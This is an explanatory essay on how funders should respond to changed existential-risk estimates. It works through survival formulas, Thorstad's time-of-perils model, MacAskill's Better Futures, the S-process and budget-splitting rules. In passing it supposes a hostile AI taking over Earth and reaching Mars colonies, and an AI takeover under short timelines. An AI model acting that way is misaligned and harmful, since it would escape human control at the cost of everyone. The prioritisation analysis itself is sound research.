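After revising a risk estimate, a funder still has to decide how it should affect the next grant. If each dollar removes a fixed fraction of a risk, doubling the risk doubles the value of spending that dollar. For example, a programme that removes a hundredth of a risk would lower a 10% risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 20% risk by 0.2 points.

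Other work reduces risk by a fixed number of percentage points. A vaccine against one virus removes the chance that this virus will cause a catastrophe, however many other dangerous viruses exist. If researchers double their estimate of pandemic risk because they have discovered other threats, the vaccine does no more good than before. The three-factor formula handles this case only if the assessor halves tractability when importance doubles. Someone who updates importance alone will wrongly conclude that the vaccine has become twice as valuable.

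### When humanity has to survive several risks

Removing one risk does little good if another catastrophe happens anyway. For two independent risks with probabilities a and b,

> chance of surviving both = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

If two risks are independent and one is 10%, cutting the other by one percentage point raises the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 0.9 points. If the first risk is 50%, the same cut adds only 0.5 points. Work on one risk therefore becomes less valuable as other risks rise and more valuable as they fall. The effect is small if the risks are small. On Ord's estimates, cutting AI risk from 10% to 5% would make work on engineered pandemics about 6% more valuable.

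When risks are larger, the benefit of removing one depends much more on the others. If humanity faces one risk of 10% and another of 90%, its chance of surviving both is 9%. Removing the 10% risk raises that chance to 10%, a gain of one point. Removing the 90% risk raises it to 90%, a gain of 81 points. The larger risk is nine times as probable, but removing it improves the chance of survival by 81 times as much.

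The same ratio applies to smaller cuts, as long as they remove an equal fraction of each risk. Cutting a by a fraction f adds f × a × (1 − b) to the chance of survival, and cutting b by the same fraction adds f × b × (1 − a). Dividing both by (1 − a)(1 − b) leaves f × a/(1 − a) and f × b/(1 − b), so the benefits of equal fractional cuts are proportional to the risks' odds. The odds are 1 to 9 for a 10% risk and 9 to 1 for a 90% risk. Ord rated AI three times as risky as engineered pandemics, and using odds raises that ratio only to 3.2.

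These results depend on the risks being independent. *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, a forum post, makes the same assumption. One reader doubted it because some uncertainties, such as whether humanity could recover from a collapse, affect many risks at once. If risks of 10% and 50% are independent, removing the smaller one adds five points to the chance of survival. It adds ten points if the two catastrophes would never happen in the same future, and none if the less likely one would happen only in futures where the other does too.

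### How people divide a budget among risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested whether people account for this interaction. They asked online participants in the United States to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to prevent three independent catastrophes. Participants saw the chance of each catastrophe and how many percentage points the whole budget would cut from it. Half the budget would achieve half the reduction. Each person solved six problems from a set of 120, and the analysis covers the 2,072 people who passed an attention check.

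The best way to divide a budget among risks depends on each risk's ratio s ÷ g, where s is the chance of surviving the risk without new money and g is how much the whole budget would add to that chance. The first dollar should go to the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending on a risk raises its ratio, and once it equals the next lowest, the two risks should get equal shares of any further money. If the budget would remove the same fraction of every risk, the first dollar should go to the risk most likely to cause a catastrophe.

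| | Chance of survival without new money | Points the whole budget would add | s ÷ g | Best share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First risk | 20% | 40 | 0.5 | 75% |
| Second risk | 40% | 40 | 1 | 25% |
| Third risk | 90% | 5 | 18 | 0% |

Without new money, the chance of surviving all three risks is 7.2%. The best division of new money raises it to 22.5%, while an even split raises it to 16.3%.

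Participants rightly gave more money to risks that funding would reduce more. But they gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive, and on average they divided the budget too evenly. Some of this evenness may come from averaging across people who favoured different risks. In a second experiment, Elga and colleagues described the projects by how much they would raise the chance of survival. They also told some participants the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that chance. Neither change improved the answers. However, 59% of the participants who saw the multipliers failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

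Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, so they don't have to compare projects one at a time. The study tested members of the public, so policymakers and professional grantmakers might do better. It also used chances of survival ranging from 1% to 99%. When every risk is small, adding up the percentage points removed from each risk gives nearly the right answer, and the mistakes that participants made would matter much less.

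### Why work may matter most at middling probabilities

A fixed fractional cut becomes hard to believe when catastrophe is almost certain. Removing a tenth of a 99% risk would raise the chance of survival from 1% to 10.9%, and whatever made the outlook so bad would probably make such a large improvement expensive. A different assumption is that effort steadily shifts the log-odds of catastrophe, which *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) defines for a probability p as

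> log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The log-odds scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. Lowering a risk from 50% to about 9% takes the same shift as lowering it from 9% to 1%, because each step divides the odds by ten. A small shift in log-odds changes a probability p by about p(1 − p) times the size of the shift.

| Risk | p(1 − p) | Effect of the same effort, compared with a 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
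| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.2 times |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.3 times |
| 80% | 0.16 | 3.4 times |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.2 times |

Extra work on a risk, like extra votes in an election, is most likely to change the outcome when the result is close. If the risk is 1%, humanity will almost certainly survive without the extra work, and if it is 99%, so much is going wrong that one more contribution will rarely be enough. When a funder's estimate rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%, the value of the work rises only about fivefold. If the estimate then rises to 95%, the value falls back to where it started.

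The model assumes that a given amount of work shifts the log-odds equally far at every level of risk, which nobody has shown to be true. The effect of the work also depends on why a funder's estimate is near 50%. Someone may put the risk from AI at 50% because they give equal credence to a theory that puts it at 1% and another that puts it at 99%. If work shifts the log-odds under whichever theory is true, its effect is proportional to 0.0099 in either case, about 1/25 of the table's figure for a 50% risk.

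The result also changes when people compare several independent risks that humanity faces at the same time. The gain from reducing one risk is then divided by 1 − p, where p is the probability of that risk, as when calculating odds.

| What a dollar removes | Value when this is the only risk | Ranking among several independent risks | Advantage of a 90% risk over a 10% risk in that ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
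| A fixed number of points | The same at any p | 1/(1 − p) | 9 times |
| A fixed fraction | Proportional to p | p/(1 − p) | 81 times |
| A fixed amount of log-odds | Proportional to p(1 − p) | p | 9 times |

If a dollar achieves the same amount in each field by one of these measures, the largest risk therefore still comes first. The peak at middling probabilities matters instead when choosing between work on existential risk and other causes, such as poverty.

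A high probability of catastrophe doesn't mean that any one person can do much about it. Thornley (2026) makes this point in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, about people who defend AI safety work by citing a high risk. A Pascal's mugging is a case in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit seems to demand a sacrifice. Whether AI safety is such a case depends on the chance that a person's own work averts the catastrophe, which may be tiny even when the catastrophe is likely. *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that this chance is high enough, because most people are within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. A reader replied that the same person also has a small chance of causing the catastrophe.

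### Thorstad's argument

The calculations so far give survival the same value whatever the risk. But if the danger continues, humanity could survive this century and die out in the next, so a higher risk leaves less of a future to save. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that pessimism about existential risk therefore tends to weaken the case for reducing it. He extends a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

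In the simplest version, each century that humanity survives has value v, and each brings the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so

> expected value of the future = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r) ÷ r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of value. At 0.1% it comes to 999.

Someone now lowers the risk in this century only. If humanity survives the century, it gains v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which add up to v/r. An absolute cut of δ gives humanity an extra chance δ of receiving that amount. A cut by a fraction f lowers the probability by f × r. Therefore

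> value of an absolute cut = δ × v ÷ r
>
> value of a fractional cut = (f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk because, although it prevents ten times as many extinctions in expectation, each survival leads to a future a tenth as long. An absolute cut is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

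A fractional cut also can't be worth more than v, however long humanity might last. In Thorstad's example, an action cuts this century's risk by a trillionth, so it is worth a trillionth of v. If v is a century of life for 8 billion people, the benefit is about ten months of one person's life, and helping a few people out of poverty might do more good.

The value of reducing an existential risk depends on its share of the total risk. Suppose the risk per century is constant at 3% from pandemics and 1% from AI, for a total of approximately 4%. Cutting this century's pandemic risk by a tenth is worth 0.1 × (3 ÷ 4) × v, or 0.075v. If the estimate for AI then rises to 17% in every century, the total is about 20%, and the same cut in pandemic risk is worth only 0.015v. The value of cutting AI risk by a tenth rises from 0.025v to 0.085v. This makes AI the higher priority, but the value of working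 on it has risen only 3.4-fold, while the estimated risk has risen 17-fold.

According to the forum post *Existential risk*, Ord has said that reducing the risk is worthwhile whether it is high or low. If the risk is low, the future is likely to be long, so a small reduction protects a great deal, while a high risk has probably been neglected, so extra work should reduce it more. The first reason rests on the same relationship as the formula δ × v ÷ r. The second depends on how much work people are already doing, so it has weakened for AI as funding has grown.

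Thorstad then relaxes the model's assumptions one by one. Future centuries might be better than this one because more people are alive or their lives go better. If value grows linearly, the tenth century from now is ten times as good as this one; if it grows quadratically, it is a hundred times as good. A fractional cut in risk is then worth f × v ÷ r under linear growth and f × v × (2 − r) ÷ r² under quadratic growth.

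| Value of cutting this century's risk by 10% | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear growth | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic growth | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |

Growth makes reducing risk more valuable at every level of risk, but the value rises most when the risk is low. When the risk is high, even reducing it in every future century at once adds little value unless the reduction is large. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently lowering it by a tenth is worth about 0.56v, while lowering it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

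### How a time of perils reverses the result

Most people who think existential risk is high don't expect it to stay high forever. The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now and will be very low if humanity survives the present period. Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with a risk of r in each, followed by a permanent lower risk q. Thorstad shows that cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

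> f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − q) ÷ q

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, which is always less than v. The second is the gain from the safe period afterwards, which can be enormous. For a 10% cut when r is 20%, the total is as follows.

| Later risk per century | Dangerous period of 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
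| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v |

The work is worth far more than 0.1v only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first person has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and should spend heavily on safety. The second has almost no chance of surviving the year, so protection for one day achieves very little.

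With a single dangerous century, the formula simplifies to f × r × v ÷ q. Doubling the present risk then doubles the value of reducing it, so the pessimistic result disappears. With more dangerous centuries, raising the risk eventually lowers the value of reducing it. If the safe period holds nearly all the value, the work is worth most when r is 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. That is 50% for two centuries and 20% for five. Above that level, humanity's lower chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries outweighs the larger gain from reducing the risk in one century.

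A funder whose risk estimate rises therefore has to ask which centuries the new evidence concerns. If engineered pandemics look more dangerous this century but no harder to manage afterwards than previously thought, prevention now becomes more valuable. If the evidence shows that biology will always favour attackers, humanity's expected future is shorter, so the higher estimate may add nothing to the value of prevention now.

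### Thorstad's objections to the time of perils

Pessimists usually think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies. Future technologies will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will grow. A pessimist needs a reason to expect a large fall instead, such as the 200-fold drop from 20% to 0.1% per century. Thorstad examines three possible reasons and finds none strong enough.

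One reason to expect existential risk to fall sharply and soon is that humanity will become wiser. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought technology had outrun wisdom, and Ord hopes that humanity as a whole will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would happen quickly or lower the risk by so much. China and India each have more than 15% of the world's population. Even a single world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either has now, and so less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction. Voters might also reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

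A 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner offers an economic argument. As people grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. In the model, existential risk rises and then falls towards zero, as some economists expect pollution to do. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but notes that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. The risks that most worry pessimists come from technology, which also supplies the tools for safety. For example, research into deflecting asteroids could also help someone steer one towards Earth. The model also assumes that societies spend the best amount on safety, but in practice each country has a reason to let others pay.

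The third argument relies on space settlement, because no single disaster could strike people on many planets. Thorstad accepts that settlements would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only about 1 in 10,000 per century. A hostile AI that controlled the Earth could probably reach a colony on Mars, and so could a group spreading an engineered disease. The distance between stars might offer real protection, but settling other star systems would take many millennia, far too long for the time of perils to be short. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad's view, Rendall (2024) also suspects that humanity won't last in the long run without "a real game-changer".

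Thorstad deliberately leaves out a fourth possibility, that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a serious gap, because many people who rank AI first expect this to happen. If AI either destroys humanity or makes it safe within a few decades, N is one, and the larger the AI risk is, the more valuable it is to reduce it. But nobody knows whether AI would make later centuries safe. It might instead keep producing new weapons for as long as people have rivals.

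A funder can act on the hypothesis without being convinced of it. Someone might give a 5% chance to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, and a 95% chance to a constant risk of 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth 0.05 × 16v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 0.9v, nine times its value under constant risk. Most of this value comes from the less likely scenario, so the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well.

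### Protecting the future or improving it

A low risk leaves less room to improve humanity's chance of survival, and there may be more room to improve the future itself. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, represents the value of the future as a product:

> expected value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance that humanity avoids a future of almost no value this century. F is how good the future will be in that case, as a share of the best feasible future. MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, illustrates the model with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which are close to his own views. The expected value is then 8% of the best future. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, and so would raising F to 12.5%. Raising F to 100% would bring the expected value to 80%, which is 36 times the gain from removing all the risk.

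The possible gain from improving the future, divided by the possible gain from ensuring survival, is (S ÷ (1 − S)) × ((1 − F) ÷ F), which is the odds of survival multiplied by the odds against a flourishing future. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), by MacAskill and Philip Trammell, gives a range from about 1.9, when S is 65% and F is 50%, to 9,801, when S is 99% and F is 1%. But if S is only 20% and F is 50%, the ratio is 0.25, which makes survival the larger problem. In this model, a higher risk this century strengthens the case for reducing that risk relative to the case for improving the future, because improvements matter only if humanity survives.

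The ratio compares only the sizes of the problems. Forethought guesses that improving the future is also 10 to 100 times more neglected. MacAskill sees tractability as the strongest objection. A single foundation can pay for alignment research or protective equipment, but fair rules for using space or for the treatment of digital minds would need many governments to agree. Governments may also not agree on such rules before superintelligence arrives.

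*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* also objects to Forethought's model itself, because it treats the quality of the future as a product of positive factors when the future could easily be worse than nothing. If F were negative, raising the chance of survival would do harm. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote part of the series with MacAskill, replied in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that they had left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they considered them unimportant or very unlikely.

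Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Forethought counts a future as a failure to survive only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100%. If the future's expected value is 8%, a permanent tyranny worth 0.5% would destroy about 94% of that value. Greaves would call that an existential catastrophe, while in MacAskill's model humanity has survived but reached a poor future. A funder working to prevent lasting tyranny may therefore be doing the same work under either definition. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that people should focus only on existential risk if likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but they doubt that futures fall into only those two groups.

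A high risk can also be evidence about the quality of the future people would save. Forethought imagines two equally likely worlds. One is well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%. The other is badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world, because most catastrophes would happen there. The average F of the future they save is therefore 1.9%, about a fifth of the overall average.

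The same issue arises in choosing which AI timeline to focus on. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares preparing for AI research to be fully automated by 2027 with preparing for this to happen by 2035. The authors think an AI takeover is more likely in the earlier case, which leaves more risk to remove. But they estimate that a future without a takeover would be 30% to 50% more valuable in the later case, partly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. Work aimed at the earlier date would therefore have to remove 30% to 50% more risk to do as much good. The authors think researchers who can start immediately may manage this, but funders will probably do better to focus on the later date because spending large sums well takes time.

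Priorities also depend on what could follow a catastrophe. If a disease killed every human but left other animals alive, another intelligent species might evolve and build a civilisation, which Forethought considers more likely than not. An AI that took over the Earth and spread into space would probably prevent that. If that is right, preventing human extinction from a pandemic protects less of the long-term future than preventing an equally probable AI takeover, although the loss to people alive today would be just as great.

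### Extinction risk and impatience

A greater risk may also make people less willing to invest in the future. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use an economic model to separate two reasons for impatience, the risk of one's own death and the risk of human extinction. The two risks are equivalent for someone who cares only about themselves. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves can partly make up for their own death by having children, who will enjoy whatever the parent saved, but having children offers no such protection against human extinction.

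The discount factor is the weight that people give to a benefit one period later. If M is the risk of extinction in each period, m is each person's risk of dying from other causes and b is the birth rate, then

> discount factor for a selfish person = (1 − M) × (1 − m)
>
> discount factor for a family line = (1 − M) × (1 − m) × (1 + b)

When births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m) × (1 + b) equals one, and the family's discount factor is 1 − M. With an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the family gives a benefit fifty years away 95% of the weight of one today. At 1% a year, that weight falls to about 61%.

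Growiec and Prettner conclude that warning people about extinction could backfire by making them more impatient and so less willing to pay for prevention. They make an exception for cases where people believe a particular measure will work, because expecting a lower risk once it is in place makes people more patient again.

The conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The model shows how a rational person would weigh future benefits, but the authors did not observe whether people who learned about extinction risk became more impatient. The factor 1 − M also plays the same role as 1 − r in Thorstad's model, where a one-off fractional cut in risk is worth f × v at any level of risk, so a higher risk doesn't reduce the incentive to make such a cut. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the same two economists, finds that even a low probability of catastrophe from AI justifies very large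 spending on safety.

Greater impatience mainly weakens the case for projects that take a long time to have any effect. If a programme needs twenty years to lower any risk, the chance that extinction comes first is 2% at an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, and 18% at an annual risk of 1%. A higher risk estimate can therefore be a reason to move money from slow projects to quick ones within a field, even if the field's ranking stays the same.

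## Methods for comparing risks and dividing a budget

A funder with a large budget needs more than a ranking of causes, because each dollar given to the top cause lowers the value of the next dollar there, and at some point another cause becomes a better use of money. The funder does the most good when the last dollar does equal good in every cause that receives money, since otherwise moving money from one cause to another would do more good. A cause should get nothing if even its first dollar would do less good than the last dollar elsewhere.

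### Spending in proportion to risk and tractability

Under logarithmic returns, the rule leads to a simple formula. Let r be the size of a risk, t its tractability and x the money already in the field. The risk removed by the next dollar is then

> marginal value = r × t ÷ x

For two causes A and B, the last dollar does equal good when

> r(A) × t(A) ÷ x(A) = r(B) × t(B) ÷ x(B)

Rearranging gives x(A) ÷ x(B) = [r(A) × t(A)] ÷ [r(B) × t(B)], so spending should be proportional to risk times tractability. A risk that is three times as large and equally tractable should get three times as much money.

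Suppose, for illustration, that three causes have risks of 10%, 3% and 0.1%, and receive $200 million, $100 million and $30 million a year, respectively. Suppose also that 1% more money for any cause would remove 0.01% of that cause's risk. The table shows how much risk the next dollar would remove, in basis points per billion dollars.

| | Cause A | Cause B | Cause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original risks and spending | 50 | 30 | 3.3 |
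| A's spending rises to $1.6 billion | 6.3 | 30 | 3.3 |
| A's risk then triples to 30% | 18.8 | 30 | 3.3 |

Cause A has the higher marginal value at first. When its funding rises eightfold, its marginal value falls to an eighth, below B's. Even if A's risk then triples, B's marginal value is still 1.6 times A's. Independent risks strictly require ranking by odds, which would reduce that ratio to about 1.2.

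The marginal value of funding a cause stays the same only if its risk grows by the same factor as its funding. Cause A's risk would have to reach 80% to restore the original 50 basis points per billion dollars. If its funding had grown more than tenfold, no risk estimate could restore that value, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

For the original risks, the ideal split of the original $330 million budget is about 76% for A ($252 million), 23% for B ($76 million) and 1% for C ($2.5 million). Cause C is therefore heavily overfunded, although it receives the least money.

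A new donor usually can't take money back from overfunded causes. In the original case, the donor should give the first $133 million entirely to A, which brings A's marginal value down to B's, and then divide further gifts between A and B in the ratio 10 to 3. C should get nothing until A and B have received about $3.6 billion of new money.

Correcting a wrong division reduces risk by less than the differences in marginal value might suggest. If returns are logarithmic, moving the original $330 million to its ideal shares would reduce risk as much as increasing all three budgets by 10%. After A's funding has grown to $1.6 billion, with its risk still at 10%, moving to the ideal division would be equivalent to an 18% increase. This gain is modest compared with B's nearly fivefold lead in marginal value because the lead shrinks as money moves.

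### The same example with slower diminishing returns

These results depend on η, which sets how steeply marginal value falls as a field grows. If η is 0.5 instead of 1, and marginal value is still proportional to risk in fields of equal size, A's marginal value starts at 2.4 times B's. When A's funding rises to $1.6 billion, B's marginal value is 1.2 times A's. Tripling A's risk then raises A's marginal value to 2.5 times B's, whereas under logarithmic returns (η = 1) it stayed below B's.

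In general, a risk has to grow by the funding factor raised to the power η, and ideal spending is proportional to (r × t)^(1/η).

| η | Growth in risk needed to offset an eightfold rise in funding | Ideal shares for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 92%, 8% and 0.01% |
| 1 | 8 times | 76%, 23% and 1% |
| 2 | 64 times | 61%, 33% and 6% |

When returns diminish slowly, a funder should concentrate on the largest risk and respond strongly to new estimates of it. When they diminish quickly, the funder should spread money more evenly, and changes in funding matter more than changes in risk.

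### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) applies the rule of equal marginal returns to individual grants through its S-process, where S stands for simulation. According to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed the process around an app that simulates grantmaking.

1. The funders agree on six evaluators, called recommenders, who read the applications.
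2. For each application, a recommender draws a curve showing how the value of the next dollar falls as the grant grows. The recommender chooses the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between them.
3. The recommenders meet several times to discuss their disagreements, and revise their curves.
4. The funders draw similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much they value letting each one direct another dollar.
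5. An algorithm allocates the money in steps of $1,000. Each step goes to the recommender whom the funder values most at that point, and then to the application that this recommender values most. The algorithm updates the curves and repeats until it has allocated the budget.
6. The funders decide whether to accept the result.

In an invented example, a recommender with $1 million to give values the first dollar to a research group at 10 points and the first dollar to a policy group at 6. The value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $1 million for the research group and $600,000 for the policy group. The algorithm gives the first $400,000 to the research group, which brings the value of that group's next dollar down to 6 points. It then alternates between the two groups until the research group has $700,000 and the policy group has $300,000. At that point,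 the next dollar is worth 3 points at either group.

If the recommender had only $500,000, the research group would get $450,000 and the policy group $50,000, and the next dollar would be worth 5.5 points. The standard for winning a grant therefore rises automatically when money is short. New risk estimates affect grants only if recommenders redraw their curves. If the recommender tripled the value assigned to the research group's work at every level of funding, the group's share of the $1 million would rise only from $700,000 to $850,000, because the recommender still thinks the group can't use more than $1 million.

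### Where the S-process breaks down

The curves give applicants a reason to ask for more than they need. Suppose the research group persuades the recommender that it could use up to $2 million. If its first dollar is still worth 10 points, its curve falls half as fast, and its grant rises from $700,000 to about $933,000. The policy group loses more than three quarters of its grant, although nobody's opinion of its work has changed.

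A second weakness is that recommenders have no common unit. One person's 10 points may represent much less good than another's 5, so the algorithm can equalise marginal value within each recommender's list but not across all six. Recommenders may also understate differences on their own scales. In a 2021 round, nobody entered values that differed by orders of magnitude, even though their views about the organisations' effects should have implied such differences. A recommender who mainly ranks organisations may not change the curves at all when a risk estimate triples.

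The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its S-Process to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about, according to its *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*. This helps unusual projects that a committee seeking agreement would reject. But the process is also prone to the optimizer's curse, because the most favourable of six assessments is likely to be too high. A project that five recommenders consider harmful can get money from the sixth, unless the others persuade that person or the funders intervene.

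Recommenders can also gain by understating their support for a grant. Suppose two recommenders have the same first choice, a biosecurity group, but one's second choice is an AI laboratory's critics and the other's is the laboratory's allies. Whoever pays for the biosecurity group has less left for their second choice, so each would prefer the other to pay. The process depends on recommenders reporting their views honestly even when they can see that a different answer would get a result they prefer.

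Recommenders also have little time. The blogger thezvi (2025), who has been a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that it was impossible to seriously investigate every promising application in 2024 or 2025, and that he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He had struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but by 2025 many good organisations were growing beyond what the recommenders could support. A precise algorithm can therefore divide millions of dollars using curves that someone drew after a few hours' reading. It also funds only applicants, so a risk that nobody has applied to work on gets nothing, however neglected it is.

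thezvi objects to relying on marginal value alone as well. If donors pay only for what an organisation couldn't otherwise do, managers have a reason to leave their best programme without money and ask donors to rescue it. An organisation that protects its core work will seem to need less help. Donors can reduce this problem by agreeing to share the cost of good organisations, even when any one of them could leave the bill to the others.

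### Simulating the value of a project

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. For a project on existential risk, users enter its cost, the chances that it will succeed, do nothing or backfire, and how much it would change the risk. They also choose assumptions about the future, such as how long humanity might survive and how many people there might be. Many inputs are ranges, so the model repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the result, producing an average and a spread of outcomes.

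A project's average effect can be very sensitive to small probabilities. Suppose a $10 million project has a 7% chance of lowering a risk by 10 basis points, a 3% chance of raising it by the same amount and a 90% chance of doing nothing. On average it removes 0.4 basis points, at a cost of $25 million per basis point. If the chance of raising the risk is 5% instead of 3%, the cost doubles to $50 million per basis point. If that chance is 7%, the project has no effect on average, and if it is higher, the project does harm on average.

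Rare outcomes can also make a simulation unreliable. If a project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, 10,000 random draws have a 37% chance of including no success. The estimated benefit would then be zero, even though success might account for nearly all the project's expected value. Running more draws fixes this, but the 1 in 10,000 estimate could still be wrong.

Assumptions about future people mainly affect how existential-risk work compares with other causes. Averting one basis point of extinction risk saves an expected 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. At $100 million per basis point, the cost is $125 per life, far less than the several thousand dollars that the best global health charities are usually thought to need. At $10 billion per basis point, the cost is $12,500 per life, and the case for preferring existential-risk work would depend on counting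 future generations.

A model of this kind doesn't automatically account for new money in a field. If other donors have already paid for the best projects, the user has to enter a smaller effect for the next one. A higher risk estimate raises the result only if the user has entered the project's effect as a fraction of the risk.

In 2024 Rethink Priorities added tools for dividing a budget. One builds a portfolio from estimates of cost-effectiveness and how quickly returns diminish, along with how much risk the donor will accept. Here "risk" means the chance that the donor's money achieves little. For example, a donor might choose between saving 100 lives for certain and a 1% chance of saving 20,000. The gamble saves 200 lives on average, but a donor who strongly wants to make a difference may choose the certain 100. Much work on existential risk resembles the gamble, so this preference would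 move money away from all such work even if estimates of the existential risks themselves stayed the same.

Another tool represents competing moral views as delegates in a parliament. The user gives each view a number of seats and chooses how the delegates vote or bargain. The same moral views can produce different budgets under different rules, because some rules maximise the average rating of the result while others protect minority views. Such tools are most useful for finding out which assumption a decision depends on most. If the best portfolio changes completely when one doubtful input varies within its plausible range, a funder should investigate that input before moving much money.

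### One funding bar for every cause

A funding bar applies the rule of equal marginal returns without requiring a central office to evaluate every grant. Staff in each field approve every grant that clears the bar, and if they all estimate returns in the same way, the last grants approved in each field will be about equally good.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has used an explicit bar for grants in global health and wellbeing. It compares the good done per dollar granted with the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and in 2021 its bar was about 1,000 times that value. It assumes that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their income, so a dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone living on $500 a year. A grant at the bar therefore had to do about ten times as much good per dollar as giving cash to such a person.

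Suppose one funder controls all the money for causes A, B and C and sets a bar of 20 basis points per billion dollars. With the original risks and logarithmic returns, A would receive $500 million, B $150 million and C $5 million, for a total of $655 million. If the funder's budget grew to $1 billion, the bar would have to fall to about 13 basis points per billion, and every cause would get about 50% more.

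A new risk estimate changes the relative budgets. If A's risk triples and the total stays at $655 million, more grants in A clear the old bar than the funder can afford. The bar has to rise to about 51 basis points per billion, which gives A $594 million, B $59 million and C $2 million. B loses 60% of its money even though its risk and tractability haven't changed. Staff working on B might reasonably ask how reliable A's new estimate is before accepting this cut.

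The bar also has to allow for future spending. A funder who can find only a few good projects this year may do better to save money than to lower the bar until the annual budget is gone. A common bar will also send too much money to one cause if its staff estimate effects optimistically while another cause's staff estimate them conservatively. Having each team reassess a sample of the other's grants would help to reveal this difference.

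### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Open Philanthropy judged its causes by more than one standard. In 2016 its co-founder Holden Karnofsky described an approach called worldview diversification, in which a funder gives substantial resources to each of several plausible worldviews. A worldview is a set of values and beliefs that favours a particular kind of giving. One might give great weight to future generations, another to people living in poverty today and a third to farm animals. The funder first divides money among the worldviews and then looks for the best grants within each budget.

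Separate budgets for different worldviews limit the harm if one of them is mistaken. If a funder held all grants to a single bar, counting trillions of future people could lead it to spend almost the entire budget on reducing extinction risk, because even a tiny reduction would appear to outweigh everything else. Diversification also lets a funder support good opportunities in several fields before returns diminish, and learn enough about each field to expand later.

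Giving each worldview a fixed budget stops money from moving between worldviews when estimates change. If the estimate of total existential risk rises from 13% to 33%, a funder that applies a single bar to all grants might move money from global health to existential risk, while a funder with fixed budgets would leave both budgets unchanged. The funder with fixed budgets can still change its priorities among AI, pandemics and nuclear war, which usually fall within the same budget, unless it also gives each of those causes a fixed budget.

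In the three-cause example, suppose the funder fixes the budgets at $500 million, $150 million and $5 million, and the estimate of A's risk then triples from 10%. If the new estimate is right, extra money now removes 60 basis points of risk per billion dollars in A but only 20 in B and C. Moving to the new ideal division would then do as much good as a 7% increase in every budget. If the funder moves the money but A's risk was 10% all along, the mistake does as much harm as cutting every budget by about 8%.

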